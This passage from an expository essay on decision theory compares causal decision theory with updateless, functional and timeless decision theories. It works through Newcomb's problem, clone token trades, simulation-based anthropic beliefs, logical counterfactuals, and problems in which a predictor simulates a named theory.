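Some causal theorists try to get the benefits of cooperation without changing the rule. Suppose the organiser of the mirror game tells you the rules tonight and will clone you tomorrow morning. What you do to yourself tonight will then help cause the clone's behaviour. If you bind yourself to give, the clone will be bound too, and you will get $200. If you don't, you will both keep and get $100. Under CDT, you should therefore bind yourself, and a CDT program that can edit its own code would rewrite itself. In Schwarz's game, you would likewise bind yourself to option 2 and secure a payoff of 1.

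The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a causal theorist who holds that, in Newcomb's problem, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. An agent who arrives without the disposition may have prepared badly, but taking two boxes is still better at that point. The disposition has to be strong enough that the agent takes one box even after recognizing this. In the clone case, if you can still reconsider once you are in the room, CDT will recommend keeping, and your clone will reconsider too.

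Timing is a more serious limit. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that works from your DNA. No commitment you make after birth affects its prediction, so CDT still recommends taking both boxes. To get a different answer, you would have to imagine choosing your own genes before you were born.

A CDT program that rewrites itself on Tuesday will therefore give its token to a copy made on Wednesday but keep it against a copy made on Monday, even if the Monday copy is certain to make the same choice. A causal theorist will say this is correct, because the program can influence only the Wednesday copy. Against a BOT^CDT that somebody finished writing last year, binding yourself to give would only lose you your token. The repair therefore makes CDT agree with UDT only about opponents that don't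 yet exist when the program rewrites itself.

### Believing that you may be the simulation

The other repair changes the player's beliefs instead of its program. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, starts from the claim that a reliable predictor almost certainly works by simulating you. The simulated player has the same thoughts as the real one, so you can't tell which you are. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

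Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are real. Cooper and colleagues calculate the average advantage of one-boxing as 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. Neal gets the same figure and recommends taking one box against such a predictor, while still defending CDT.

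One commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objected that CDT doesn't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. Others replied that the events happen in the normal causal order, since the simulated player chooses, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real player chooses. Being unsure which player you are is stranger than most uncertainty, but people are often unsure of their place in the world. For example, someone might know that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

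The calculation also assumes that a simulated player wants the real one to get the money. The student admitted that the idea might fail here. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about someone almost identical to itself. If you didn't care, only the case in which you are real would matter to you, and you would take both boxes.

This assumption matters more in the mirror game, where the clone is a player with its own winnings. Suppose the clone cares only about the original's money, and you think you are equally likely to be either one. Giving costs you $100 if you are the original and gets the original $200 if you are the clone, so on average giving is $50 better. But if each player wants money for itself, keeping is worth $100 more to you whichever one you are, so uncertainty about your identity doesn't affect your choice.

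The probability you assign to being the simulation can also matter. Cooper and colleagues model an unreliable predictor as one that simulates you only some of the time and otherwise guesses at random. A world with a simulation contains two of you, and philosophers disagree about whether that should raise your confidence that you are in such a world. *Halfers* think it should not, while *thirders* give each world more weight the more copies of you it contains. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss.

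In their example of a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy, the halfer and thirder views both favour one box, but they can disagree in the token trade. Suppose the opponent simulates you with probability 60% and otherwise gives or keeps at random, and that your simulation cares about your winnings. A policy of giving earns $160 on average, and a policy of keeping earns $140. A halfer assigns a 30% chance to being the simulation, so giving seems to lose $10 (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100). A thirder assigns a 37.5% chance (0.6/1.6), so giving seems to gain $12.50 (0.375 × 200 − 0.625 × 100). Under CDT, therefore, only the thirder chooses to give, which is the policy that earns more on average.

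### What Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

Cooper and colleagues ask how generally this works. Their standard is the *ex ante* best policy, the one that scores best when evaluated before the game with the opponent responding to it. They assume that players can randomise, and they count a policy as allowed by CDT if it is ratifiable.

In a 1997 theorem, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that causal decision theory (CDT) always allows the policy that is best as judged in advance, provided that every other relevant party is an exact copy of the player and the player's beliefs follow *generalised thirding*. Under generalised thirding, the player's confidence that they are in a given position is proportional to how often, on average, they or a copy will be in it.

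Cooper and colleagues extend the result to parties that only resemble the player. They represent the resemblance with a *dependence function*, which describes how another party's behaviour varies with the player's policy. If the other party acts as though it had run the player several times and reacted to the results, the player can believe it may be any of those runs, and the theorem still holds. For other dependence functions, the theorem holds if the function is smooth, so that a small change in policy has a proportionate effect. The player then weights each position according to how strongly behaviour there responds to its policy, even if nobody is simulating anything. They call these beliefs *generalised generalised thirding*.

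CDT may also allow worse policies. With these beliefs, it allows a policy exactly when the slope of the player's expected payoff, as probability begins to shift towards an act, is zero or negative for every act. The best policy passes this test, but others can too, because the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which Theodora behaves as though she polls three simulations of Dorothea and usually follows the majority. Dorothea does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, which is worth roughly 2.19 to her. CDT also allows her never to cooperate, which is worth about 2.08, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is worth about 1.68, the least of any policy available to her.

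The beliefs can be hard to accept. Dorothea has to think it six times as likely that she is one of Theodora's simulations as that she is herself, although Theodora may only be a twin who thinks as she does. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is sure to act as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself. They also note that twins with differently coloured shoes are a problem for anyone who insists on using visible evidence about who they are. A player who sees that their room is red knows they are not the player in the green room, and CDT then tells them to keep. To avoid this, the player has to give some credence to being someone whose surroundings look different from what they see.

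The results also don't extend to dependence functions with sudden jumps. Nozick's original predictor left the box empty if the player randomised at all, so even the smallest departure from certain one-boxing emptied the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who you are will make CDT allow the best policy. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if you give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, see your act as affecting what that copy does, and give no credence to being in positions that can't occur.

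They also assume that different parties randomise independently, and show that their results can fail without this assumption. Schwarz's duplicates illustrate this simply. If the duplicates' draws are independent, the one-third mix is both the best shared policy and ratifiable. If their draws match, the best policy is to always pick option 2, but a player who expects to do that will still calculate that switching alone would get 2 instead of 1. Both duplicates receive the same payoff, so it doesn't matter which one the player believes it is.

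## Letting the opponent respond

If you let the opponent's behaviour vary with your own, it is easy to find the policy that causal theorists can reach only with special beliefs. In Schwarz's game, duplicates get 0 each from option 1 and 1 each from option 2. A player who compares these payoffs picks option 2, and has no reason to reconsider even when sure that the duplicate will do the same. UDT and FDT both work this way. Comparing the payoffs is simple, but it is much harder to say what it means to suppose that you have a policy you don't have.

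### Policy selection

To decide what to do, you list the policies you could have and work out what every other party would do if you had each one. You then calculate your average payoff under each policy, pick the policy with the highest average, and do what it prescribes for your situation.

The second step uses a dependence function, like the ones in the theorems of Cooper and colleagues. If the other party is an exact copy of you, the function returns your own policy. If the other party is a stranger whose choice has no connection with yours, the function is constant, so you get the same answer as CDT. Fallible predictors fall between these two cases.

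Dai's 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, applies the idea to a game called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega tosses a coin. After heads, Omega asks you for $100. After tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after heads. Dai writes the game as a short program that starts you off with $100 and calls your code to find out what you do. A policy of paying leaves you with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, or $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves you with $100 either way. A follower of UDT therefore pays, even after seeing the coin land heads. If Omega's predictions are right with probability *a* whatever your policy is, paying is the better policy whenever *a* is above 50.5%.

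McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the version that Dai arrived at in 2010, which scores whole policies:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a complete possible history, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent has policy f. The sum is over all histories. The algorithm finds the best f before it looks at its input, then only has to look up the act that f gives for that input.

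M is the most general form of a dependence function, and nearly everything in the theory depends on it. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies M, and described uncertainty about mathematical facts as an open problem.

An agent that chooses policies can always choose the one an act-by-act chooser would follow, but an act-by-act chooser can't always follow the policy that the first agent would choose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives this as a reason to prefer policies. But the advantage exists only when you measure it in advance. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor. She puts in the million if she expects you to leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full. Suppose also that you would take both boxes whenever the million is missing. If you leave the thousand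 when you see the million, you average $990,010, and if you take both you average $11,000. Once you can see the million, leaving the thousand costs you $1,000, but a follower of UDT or FDT still leaves it.

### Where to intervene

FDT makes similar comparisons using diagrams. Yudkowsky and Soares represent an agent's beliefs as a set of variables, with arrows from each variable to the ones it affects. To evaluate an act under CDT, they use a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They set the act variable to the option being considered, ignore the arrows leading into it, and recalculate only the variables downstream. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is not downstream of the act, so the chance that the box is full stays the same.

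The FDT diagram has an extra variable for the output of the player's decision function, with one arrow leading to the act and another to the prediction. The player intervenes on that variable instead. In simplified form, the two rules are:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(act = *a*)]

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(output = *a*)]

V is the value of the outcome, E is an average, and "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. With a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if the output is set to "one box" and 1% likely to be full if it is set to "both boxes".

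Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation that justifies drawing an arrow. Two systems have it if they compute the same function. For example, the answers that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo give to the same sum are dependent in this way. Their colours are independent even if both happen to be pink, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. A player's choice and a good prediction of it are dependent in the same way as the calculators' answers.

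The difference matters in Death in Damascus, a problem named after an old story in which a man flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death and finds Death waiting there. In the problem, Death predicts perfectly which city you will be in tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to you, and fleeing costs $1,000. A follower of FDT sees that Death will be in whichever city the decision function selects, so they stay and save the $1,000. A follower of CDT holds Death's location fixed, so one of the two cities always seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival. Suppose you can also pay $1 for a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide is worth about $499,500 more than staying. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a follower of CDT turns it down because the coin doesn't seem to improve their odds.

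You can let predictors respond without giving up causal language. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett accepts that the right kind of dependence to consider is causal, but rejects causal decision theory's advice in Newcomb's problem and proposes a "policy-based" causal theory that gives weight to predictors and simulations of the agent.

Anyone who uses such diagrams needs to know where to draw the arrows. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and say this may be the largest open problem for their theory.

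### The same winnings, two slopes

In Newcomb's problem, a simple formula can stand in for the diagram. Suppose your policy is to take one box with probability *p*, and the predictor correctly forecasts what you do with probability *a*. She fills the box either because she correctly foresees one-boxing or because she wrongly expects it, so the chance that it is full is

*f*(*p*) = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*)

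You take the opaque box whatever you do, and you take the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*. Your average winnings are therefore

V = 1,000,000 × *f* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

There are two ways to ask what happens when you raise *p*. A *partial derivative* is the rate at which V changes when *p* changes and *f* stays where it is. Here it is −1,000, so each extra percentage point of one-boxing costs you $10. A *total derivative* also counts the change in *f* that goes with the change in *p*. Since *f* rises at the rate 2*a* − 1, the total derivative is

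1,000,000 × (2*a* − 1) − 1,000

This is positive whenever *a* is above 0.5005, the threshold Lewis found. At 99% accuracy it is 979,000, the gap between the average payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. The table compares three policies at that accuracy. In the last column, the chance of a full box is fixed at 50%, which is correct for someone who actually takes one box half the time.

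| Chance of taking one box | Chance the box is full, if it responds | Winnings if it responds | Winnings if it stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $500,000 |

The two evaluations give the same result for the middle row but favour different directions from there. Both derivatives are correct, so calculus can't determine which one to use. The token trade against an exact copy has the same structure. If you raise your chance of giving from 0 to 1, you lose $100 if the copy's behaviour stays fixed, but gain $100 if the copy's chance of giving rises with yours.

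This also explains how the special beliefs of the last section work. When Cooper and colleagues give a player some credence that it is a simulation, they put back the term that CDT leaves out, because the player now counts the effect on *f* as an effect of its own act.

But a predictor's track record alone doesn't justify the total derivative. The predictor in Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians is right 80% of the time, so the formula for *f* with *a* at 0.8 could fit the town's statistics. Yet if she only looks at bowling scores, becoming more inclined to take one box without bowling any differently would not make the box more likely to be full. To use the total derivative, you have to claim that *f* would change if *your* policy changed. If the opponent runs your program, that is a claim about what would happen if the program gave a different answer.

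### Supposing that a program gives another answer

A deterministic program has only one output for a given input. If it in fact keeps its token, then "this program gives" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 is 7337". Supposing that it gives anyway requires a *logical counterfactual*, and defenders of UDT and FDT need a rule for what else to change with it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried two such rules in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

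Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt uses a diagram with a variable for each algorithm. To draw it, somebody has to recognise that two physical systems run the same algorithm, even if one is written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. Many opponents are also only partly connected to the player. For example, an opponent might match the player's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. In the token trade, giving is then worth $160 and keeping $140, which is easy to calculate because the description states the connection. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for finding such connections, or for working out how a change to one algorithm should affect the others.

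The second attempt replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. The environment is itself a program that contains the player, so the player can look for proofs of statements like "if my output is 'give', I get $200". The search uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and starts with the best outcome. In the mirror game, the player first looks for a proof that giving leads to $300, then that keeping does. It finds neither, because the copy always does the same thing as the player. It then moves down to $200, finds a proof that giving leads to it, and returns "give". Nobody has to specify where the player's copies are, since any proof about the payoff depends on what they do.

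The problem is that anything follows from a contradiction, which is the rule behind dankane's joke. If the program could prove that it won't give, it could also prove that giving leads to $300, or to anything else. A program that reasons about itself avoids this problem. If there were a proof that it won't give, its search would find the proof that giving leads to $300, and the program would give, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the program won't give.

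This defence fails when the program evaluates another agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always picks "Low" (worth 1) over "Med" (worth 2) and "High" (worth 3). It is easy to prove that this agent never picks "Med", and therefore that picking "Med" would get it 3. If the search checks "Med" before "High", it returns "Med" as the agent's best option. The method also needs an imaginary device to determine which proofs exist, and it can't handle outcomes that are only probable.

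Even sound proofs can put the better predictor at a disadvantage. In another example from Soares and Fallenstein, a person and a UDT program that can simulate the person each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person expects the program to predict their choice, so they write 9. The program does predict it and responds by writing 1.

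Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* questions whether the supposition makes sense. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square. Schwarz adds that a player who supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. It is also unclear whether you should hold FDT's answers to other problems fixed when you suppose that it gives a different answer to one problem. If you don't, you might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

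Yudkowsky and Soares concede that lacking a good account of such counterfactuals is their theory's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical problem. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This reply works well for a player that doesn't yet know what it will choose, since that player is in much the same position as the mathematician. It helps less once the player has worked out its choice and wants to know what the alternative would have brought.

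Schwarz suggests supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which involves no impossibility. Such an agent could have been in your place, and a predictor who studied that agent would have predicted A. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, imagining that you run a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor has modelled your actual function, so you would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. But that follows only if the predictor would have modelled your actual function even with a different agent in your place. If she modelled whoever was going to play, she would have modelled the different agent instead.

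Schwarz's version therefore seems to work for copies and predictors that got your program from you. Against dankane's BOT^1893463, whose author typed in the number for unrelated reasons, it recommends keeping your token, because the bot would still have given its own if you had been another kind of agent. A follower of FDT gives the token, because FDT's supposition covers every use of the function. Schwarz's example is a person who is sure that having children would make their life miserable, but whose father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the person might never have existed. So if the person follows FDT and would rather exist than not, they have children and are miserable.

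Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, so any objection to "controlling" a function's output should apply equally to controlling an act. Schwarz disagrees, because when we imagine you taking one box, we can also imagine your decision function outputting that choice, and such a person is mathematically possible. But if the laws of physics are deterministic, you could act differently only if the past were different or the laws were broken. Fusco, who defends CDT, discusses a dilemma that the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga built on this fact. Both sides therefore have to imagine something that can't happen, but only FDT's defenders have to imagine different mathematics.

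The intuitive case for letting the copy respond doesn't depend on these formal accounts. Imagine that you and your copy are deterministic programs in identical simulated rooms, light-years apart, and each room has a whiteboard. If you want a certain sentence to appear on your copy's board, you only need to write it on your own. If somebody offers you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you will fail however hard you try. It seems strange to accept this and then treat what your copy does with its token as unrelated to what you do with yours. Suppose you are 99% sure that your copy will keep its token. If you follow CDT, you hold that figure fixed and value giving at $2 and keeping at $102, yet if you give, you are certain to get $200, because your copy will give too.

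A causal theorist can reply that the $2 was never meant as a forecast, and that predicting what is on another whiteboard is not the same as putting it there. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another defence of FDT, answers that you control your algorithm's output, and since your twin runs the same algorithm, you control your twin's output too. The whiteboard example shows that people can reason reliably about an exact copy without a general theory of logical counterfactuals, though it doesn't prove that FDT's sense of "control" is the right one.

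### Turning one theory's problem into the other's

A formalism from 2025 makes it possible to compare what the two theories need to know. To state a problem for FDT, you specify F(π), the probabilities of the various outcomes if your policy is π, for every policy you could have. That isn't enough to state it for CDT. You also have to add a belief *b* about which policy you actually have, and a map K from pairs of policies to outcomes. The first policy in each pair is your actual one, and the second is the one you are supposing. The outcomes that a follower of CDT considers for policy π are then

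C(π) = Σ *b*(σ) × K(σ, π)

where the sum is over the policies σ that you might actually have. K(π, π) has to equal F(π), so the theories agree about what happens when you follow the policy you really have.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the actual policy determines what is in the opaque box and the supposed policy determines which boxes you take. K therefore includes an outcome in which you get $1,001,000, which has zero probability in F under any policy. The diagonal and the columns in dankane's table of bots differ in the same way. A follower of FDT compares entries on the diagonal, where the two policies match. A follower of CDT compares entries within a column, varying only the supposed policy while holding the actual one fixed or averaging over guesses about it.

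K must also satisfy a condition called *formal causality*, which says that if two policies would both have you behave as you do in some outcome, that outcome must have the same probability under both. Your policy can then affect the outcome only through what you actually do. When F already meets this condition, K can ignore the actual policy, and the two theories recommend the same thing.

The *self-prisoner's dilemma* shows what happens when F doesn't meet it. Omega tosses a coin and shows you the result. You then play a prisoner's dilemma against the move that Omega predicts you would have made if the coin had landed the other way. With the payoffs of the token trade, always giving gets you $200 and always keeping gets you $100. Giving after one result and keeping after the other gets you either nothing or $300, for an average of $150. A follower of FDT always gives.

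In one outcome, the coin lands heads, you give, and Omega predicts that you would also have given after tails. The policies "always give" and "give only after heads" both have you give after heads, but this outcome has probability one half under the first policy and zero under the second, so the problem is not formally causal. The natural way to translate it for CDT is to let your actual policy determine Omega's prediction and your supposed policy determine your own move. Keeping then looks better by $100 whatever you believe about yourself. For example, it appears to be worth $300 instead of $200 if you believe that you always give, and $100 instead of nothing if you believe that you always keep.

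FDT doesn't need *b* or K, but F specifies what would happen under policies you don't have, so it assumes the logical counterfactuals that nobody knows how to define. The formalism's author accepts this, and uses FDT as a standard of comparison for a different theory that is meant to do without them. That theory will eventually do as well as FDT over repeated play if the problem is *pseudocausal*. A problem is pseudocausal if, whenever one policy is certain to produce behaviour that also fits another policy, both policies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so that nothing depends on what you would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

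The self-prisoner's dilemma passes this test because heads and tails can both happen, but Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor fails it. Suppose again that you always take both boxes when the million is missing. If you would also take both on seeing the million, you will never see it. You will then only ever face an empty box, where a one-boxer would act just as you do. Yet the one-boxer finds the million and you don't, purely because of what each of you would do in front of a full box. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, a two-boxer can see the million too, and the problem becomes pseudocausal. The author considers the condition natural because no real agent is completely sure which problem it faces. An agent that saw something with zero probability should conclude that it had misunderstood the game.

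## Predictors that simulate you and predictors that simulate a named theory

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box if she expects *you* to take only that box. Suppose she never errs, but now fills the box if *a UDT agent* in your place would take only that box. This change reverses which of the two theories wins more money.

| Player | Box is full if the player would one-box | Box is full if a UDT agent would one-box |
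|---|---|---|
| **UDT** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **CDT** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A UDT agent takes one box and gets the million under either rule, because the predictor runs the agent's own calculation in both cases. A CDT agent takes both boxes under either rule, because their contents are already fixed. Under the first rule, the predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. Under the second, she works out that a UDT agent would take one box, so she fills the opaque box regardless of who is playing.

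### Two problems for timeless decision theory

In 2012, a LessWrong user called drnickbone worked this out and offered two "problematic problems" for timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of UDT.

In Problem 1, Omega announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT in this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. The transparent box always contains $1,000. A TDT agent reasons that its own choice and the simulated agent's choice come from the same calculation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Agents that don't run TDT can work out that the opaque box is full, take both and get $1,001,000. The gap grows to $900,000 if Omega puts that much in the transparent box, because the TDT agent still gets $1,000,000 while the others get $1,900,000.

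Omega needs to run only one simulation, even though the simulated agent has to hear the same announcement, which mentions a further simulation. Some commenters suspected an infinite regress, but the simulated agent never collects any money, so Omega can leave its boxes empty. If Omega never lies, it has to reword the announcement to say that either it has run the simulation or you are the agent inside it. A TDT agent can't rule out being the simulated agent, but a CDT agent can, because the simulated agent runs TDT.

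Problem 2 has ten boxes, and you may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent in this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, it used the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore its chance of taking its own least likely box, which can't be more than 10%. It reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability, and wins $100,000 on average. But then all ten boxes tie and the money is in box 1, so any other agent that follows this reasoning takes box 1 and wins $1,000,000. That advantage comes from the rule for ties, because if Omega chose at random among tied boxes, no agent could have more than a 10% chance of winning.

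drnickbone contrasted these problems with one that discriminates openly. Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the player runs TDT, and otherwise fills it. A TDT agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000, and a CDT agent that does exactly the same gets $1,001,000. Few people would hold that against TDT. In Problem 1, though, Omega doesn't examine the player at all. Anybody who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and that includes a TDT agent whose hardware fails after a normal simulation.

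### How a TDT agent might reply

These examples may show nothing about TDT in particular, since one can build a losing problem for any theory by writing the theory's name into it. That is a good reply to Problem 2, because an agent following whichever theory Omega simulates wins at most 10% of the time. It is a weaker reply to Problem 1. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, the opaque box is empty and nobody can get more than $1,000, which is what a CDT agent gets. CDT therefore loses nothing on its own version of Problem 1, just as it lost nothing against BOT^CDT.

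A better reply is that TDT gives the right answer even though other agents profit from it. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the simulated agent would take both, and TDT agents would leave with $1,000. The same point holds in a variant from the same discussion that doesn't single out either theory. Omega tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The box is full half the time, so TDT agents average $500,000 and CDT agents average $501,000.

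CDT agents still come out $1,000 ahead, although Omega treats the two theories alike. But if CDT had recommended taking one box, the box would always have been full, and CDT agents would have got $1,000,000 instead of $501,000. If TDT had recommended taking two boxes, the box would always have been empty, and TDT agents would have got $1,000 instead of $500,000. Whatever the other theory recommends, a theory's own followers get $499,000 more if it recommends taking one box. A causal theorist will object that no individual player gets to choose what a theory recommends.

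Some commenters looked for ways for TDT agents to distinguish themselves from the simulation. In one example, two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a code comment that gives the program's name. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, because he can see that his situation differs from the simulated program's. Alice still has to take only one box. A similar trick for Problem 2 adds a random bit to each TDT program, so that half of them always take box 1 and half always take box 2. If Omega simulated only one kind, the money is in the box that the other kind takes, and a TDT agent's chance of winning rises to 50%. If Omega simulated both kinds, the money is in box 3 and neither kind wins. These tricks help programs that differ from the simulated one, but Omega can still make a problem for any particular program by simulating it.

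### The anti-Newcomb problem

*Identity and quining in UDT*, by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, presents the same difficulty for UDT. In Kosoy's *anti-Newcomb problem*, Omega fills the boxes as usual, except that it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place instead of simulating the player. The second column of the table above shows the payoffs. Kosoy later added a link to drnickbone's earlier version.

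Kosoy argues that the example doesn't support CDT but does reveal a fault in how people usually define UDT. A UDT agent facing this problem would choose to rewrite itself if it could, and avoiding the need for that was supposed to be one of UDT's advantages over CDT. Kosoy attributes the fault to UDT agents locating themselves by their source code alone. Someone who builds a robot knows where it is and has no obvious reason to let it regard another machine as itself just because both run the same code.

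Kosoy proposes instead that an agent ask which successor it would have been best for its *precursor* to produce. The precursor is the programmer who wrote the agent, or an earlier version of the agent itself. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega simulates UDT whatever the precursor produces, so the precursor should produce a two-boxer. If Omega instead ran the precursor and simulated whatever agent it produced, the precursor's choice would also determine what is in the box. This would be Newcomb's problem again, and the precursor should produce a one-boxer. The difference gives some support to dankane's suggestion that it matters how the player's code came to be in the opponent.

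Kosoy then asks what happens if Omega simulates XDT, the post's name for the correct decision theory, whatever that is. Kosoy answers that an XDT agent should take both boxes and leave with $1,000. A commenter, Manfred, couldn't see why the agent shouldn't take one box and get the million instead. Kosoy replied that the precursor can't change what XDT recommends. If XDT recommends two boxes, the opaque box is empty, so a two-boxing successor gets $1,000 and a one-boxing successor gets nothing.

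Manfred thought this begged the question of what the correct theory recommends. If XDT recommends one box, the opaque box is full for everybody, and the precursor would do better to build a two-boxer, which would get $1,001,000. Kosoy defines the correct algorithm as the one that a rational precursor should build, so one-boxing fails this test and two-boxing passes it. Manfred observed that Kosoy was looking for a fixed point, whereas Manfred was looking for a maximum. A ratifiable policy differs from the best policy in the same way. XDT is stable, but it gets $1,000 from the problem that names it, while UDT gets $1,000,000 from the problem that names UDT.

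The precursor doesn't remove the need for logical counterfactuals either. An agent that reasons about its precursor may realise that the precursor probably produced an agent that reasons like itself. That again links its choice to Omega's simulation, and it may end up taking one box. Kosoy's remedy is to have the agent imagine that the precursor produced a plain list of responses, which contains no reasoning for Omega to duplicate. Wei Dai commented on the post that if the agent has more computing power than its precursor, it can calculate what the precursor produced. It would then have to consider what follows from statements it knows to be false. Kosoy suggested having the agent assess the probabilities with only as much computing power as the precursor had.

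### What makes a problem fair

Defenders of UDT and FDT usually say that a theory should do well on fair problems, and that no theory can do well on all unfair ones. So whether the named-theory problems count against UDT and FDT depends on what "fair" means. There are three cases, which differ in what determines a player's payoff.

In an *action-determined* problem, every player faces the same circumstances, and the payoff depends only on the act. In a *decision-determined* problem, the payoff can also depend on what the player would do in a simulation or after seeing something else, but two programs with the same policy always get the same payoff. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. In the remaining problems, two programs with the same policy can get different payoffs because the payoff depends on the code itself. Kosoy describes CDT as optimal for action-determined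 problems and UDT as meant to be optimal for decision-determined ones.

| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The act and what the player would do | Yes |
| Problem 1 and the anti-Newcomb problem | The act alone | Yes |
| Ten boxes, with a TDT agent simulated | The act alone | Yes |
| Open discrimination against TDT | The act and the player's program | No |

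In the named-theory problems, Omega fills the boxes the same way for every player, so they pass even the stricter test that Newcomb's problem fails. It is hard to call them unfair by these definitions without also calling Newcomb's problem unfair.

But the table compares different players. When Kosoy pointed out that the XDT version is decision-determined for every agent, Manfred answered that an XDT agent's decision, unlike any other agent's, also controls the contents of the box. As with BOT^UDT, the payoff "depends only on the act" if you vary the player, but not if you vary the output of the player's theory.

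Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. This excludes mind readers who pay people for following EDT or for what they would do in some other problem. They say FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT on all fair problems, and that they have found no intuitively fair problem where it loses. Taken literally, their definition counts the anti-Newcomb problem as fair even when the simulated player is an FDT agent, and FDT loses there by $1,000.

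A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper discusses a closely related problem. Suppose I have a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT in their examples, and I punish anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. This seems unfair to Fiona, in their view. They would compare her result with Carl's in a game where the organiser punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Carl. They admit that they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

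In the anti-Newcomb problem the translation is easy to find. The matching problem for CDT contains a simulated CDT agent, and CDT gets $1,000 in it, while FDT gets $1,000,000 in its own version. FDT comes out ahead because the comparison has become a responding-opponent evaluation. FDT's loss counts under the simple definition of fairness, and the repaired definition avoids that loss by using the kind of comparison that FDT's defenders already favoured. That may be the right way to compare theories, but a causal theorist has no reason to accept it as a neutral definition of fairness.

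William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) objects that it isn't clear what such comparisons evaluate. They could evaluate acts, agents, decision procedures or the outputs of decision procedures, and the best of one kind need not go with the best of another. In ethics, for example, a rule can have the best consequences overall even though following it on one occasion does not. MacAskill argues that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several of these when they say that FDT achieves the most utility. The choice of what to evaluate matters a great deal in the two versions of Newcomb's problem.

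| What you compare | Box follows the player | Box follows UDT |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts, with the contents of the box fixed** | Taking both is better | Taking both is better |
| **Agents placed in the same problem** | UDT does better | CDT does better |
| **Possible outputs of UDT** | "One box" is better | "One box" is better |

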